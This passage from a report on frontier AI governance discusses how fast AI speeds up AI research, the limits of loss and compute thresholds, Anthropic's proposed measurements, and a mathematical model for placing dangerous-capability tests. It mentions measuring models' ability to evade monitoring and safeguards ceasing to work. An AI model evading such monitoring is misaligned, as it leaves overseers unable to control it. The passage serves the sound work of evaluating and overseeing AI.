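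A pace of five might also be impossible without more computing power. Davidson thinks the recent doubling rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop labour from making much difference, but doesn't rule out the shortage starting to matter later. If it does, the calculation in the table underestimates how much faster people would have to work, or no speed-up in labour would be enough.

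A pace five times Anthropic's older trend of 13.6 index points a year would also be difficult to measure. At the older pace, a benchmark that could separate models over a range of 20 points would have lasted about 18 months. At 68 points a year, it would last less than four months, which is less time than AISI needed to build its hardest network.

METR's figure of 1.9 changes with assumptions about difficulty. If a result of five changed by the same proportions, it would range from 2.9 to 7.6. Anthropic could be confident that it had passed two, but it wouldn't know whether the factor was three or seven. The result would still describe benchmarks more than ordinary research. Naam reports that the length of tasks AI could handle in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts predicted.

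Even if the pace can't be known exactly, a line at around five times the old pace could be useful if crossing it required a different response. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and at that pace Anthropic would make as much progress in eleven weeks as it used to make in more than a year. Occasional visits by outside assessors would then be too slow, so they would need permanent access.

### What Anthropic proposes to measure

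Anthropic has said it plans to give outsiders such access. In September, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced that evaluators from several organisations would work inside the company. It also proposed publishing three measurements: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. The last measurement concerns the same subject as the check that Anthropic dropped from METR's assessment.

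In December, Kaplan responded to OpenAI's idea that companies should promise not to pass certain levels of prediction loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists the objections to using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, and it can change when developers alter how they train a model or format the test. A limit on loss could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

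Three Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. At the company's older pace, the ten points between the first and last represent almost nine months of progress, which a limit on loss would hardly have registered. A limit could even stop the weaker of two models:

| Model | Loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
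| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher.

Anthropic wants to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. The evasion measure would be especially useful for deciding what a model past the top threshold needs, because it shows when a safeguard is about to stop working. It could trigger a new check of the monitor even if overall capability had barely changed.

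Kaplan's remarks on training compute are a reason not to use it as the main threshold. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a rule that applied only above that number would have missed them. Outside estimates of training compute have usually been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies use large amounts of it for experiments, which a limit on training a single model does not cover.

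### Where to put new tests

A company needs tests that strong AI systems do not yet pass, whatever it puts above its top threshold. Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model of how to divide effort between tests near the abilities of current systems and tests for more severe dangers.

They place all dangers on one scale and assume that a system always fails tests above its true level. Testers estimate that level from the most severe danger they detect. A system may fail a test that it should pass, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. The chance that testers notice a system has crossed a threshold is

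P = 1 − e^(−S)

S is the combined sensitivity of the tests that lie between the threshold and the system's true level. If no tests lie in that range, S and P are both zero, however far the system is above the threshold. Tests below the threshold don't add to S.

To see why testers should divide their effort, suppose they already know that today's best system is at level 4, and the top threshold is at level 8. They have a total sensitivity of 4 to allocate. They can put it all on levels 4 to 6, all on levels 8 to 10, or half on each range.

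| Where the tests are | System at 6: average underestimate | System at 9: chance of noticing it has passed 8 | System at 10: chance of noticing it has passed 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All near the frontier | 0.5 levels | 0% | 0% |
| All on severe dangers | 2 levels | 86% | 98% |
| Half on each | 0.9 levels | 63% | 86% |

Testers who look only near the frontier follow the next system closely but never notice when a later one crosses the top threshold. If they look only for severe dangers, they don't see AI improve from level 4 to level 8, so they get no warning. Dividing their effort between the two gives them some warning and a good chance of noticing the crossing soon after it happens. In their simulations, Bova and colleagues found that this kind of balance lets testers track progress steadily and limits how late they discover that a system has crossed a threshold.

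The exact division depends on numbers nobody knows well, such as how sensitive each test is and how fast AI will improve. Real dangers also don't fit neatly on one scale. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did better on Irregular's Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. The model behind this division leaves out false alarms, so it overstates how conclusive a badly designed severe test would be.

Even good tests help only if someone acts on the results. Bova and colleagues warn that competition can discourage companies from paying for tests or from responding to what they find. A company that wants to add a level above its current highest one should therefore build the tests for it while its models still fail them, and decide then what it will do if a model passes.
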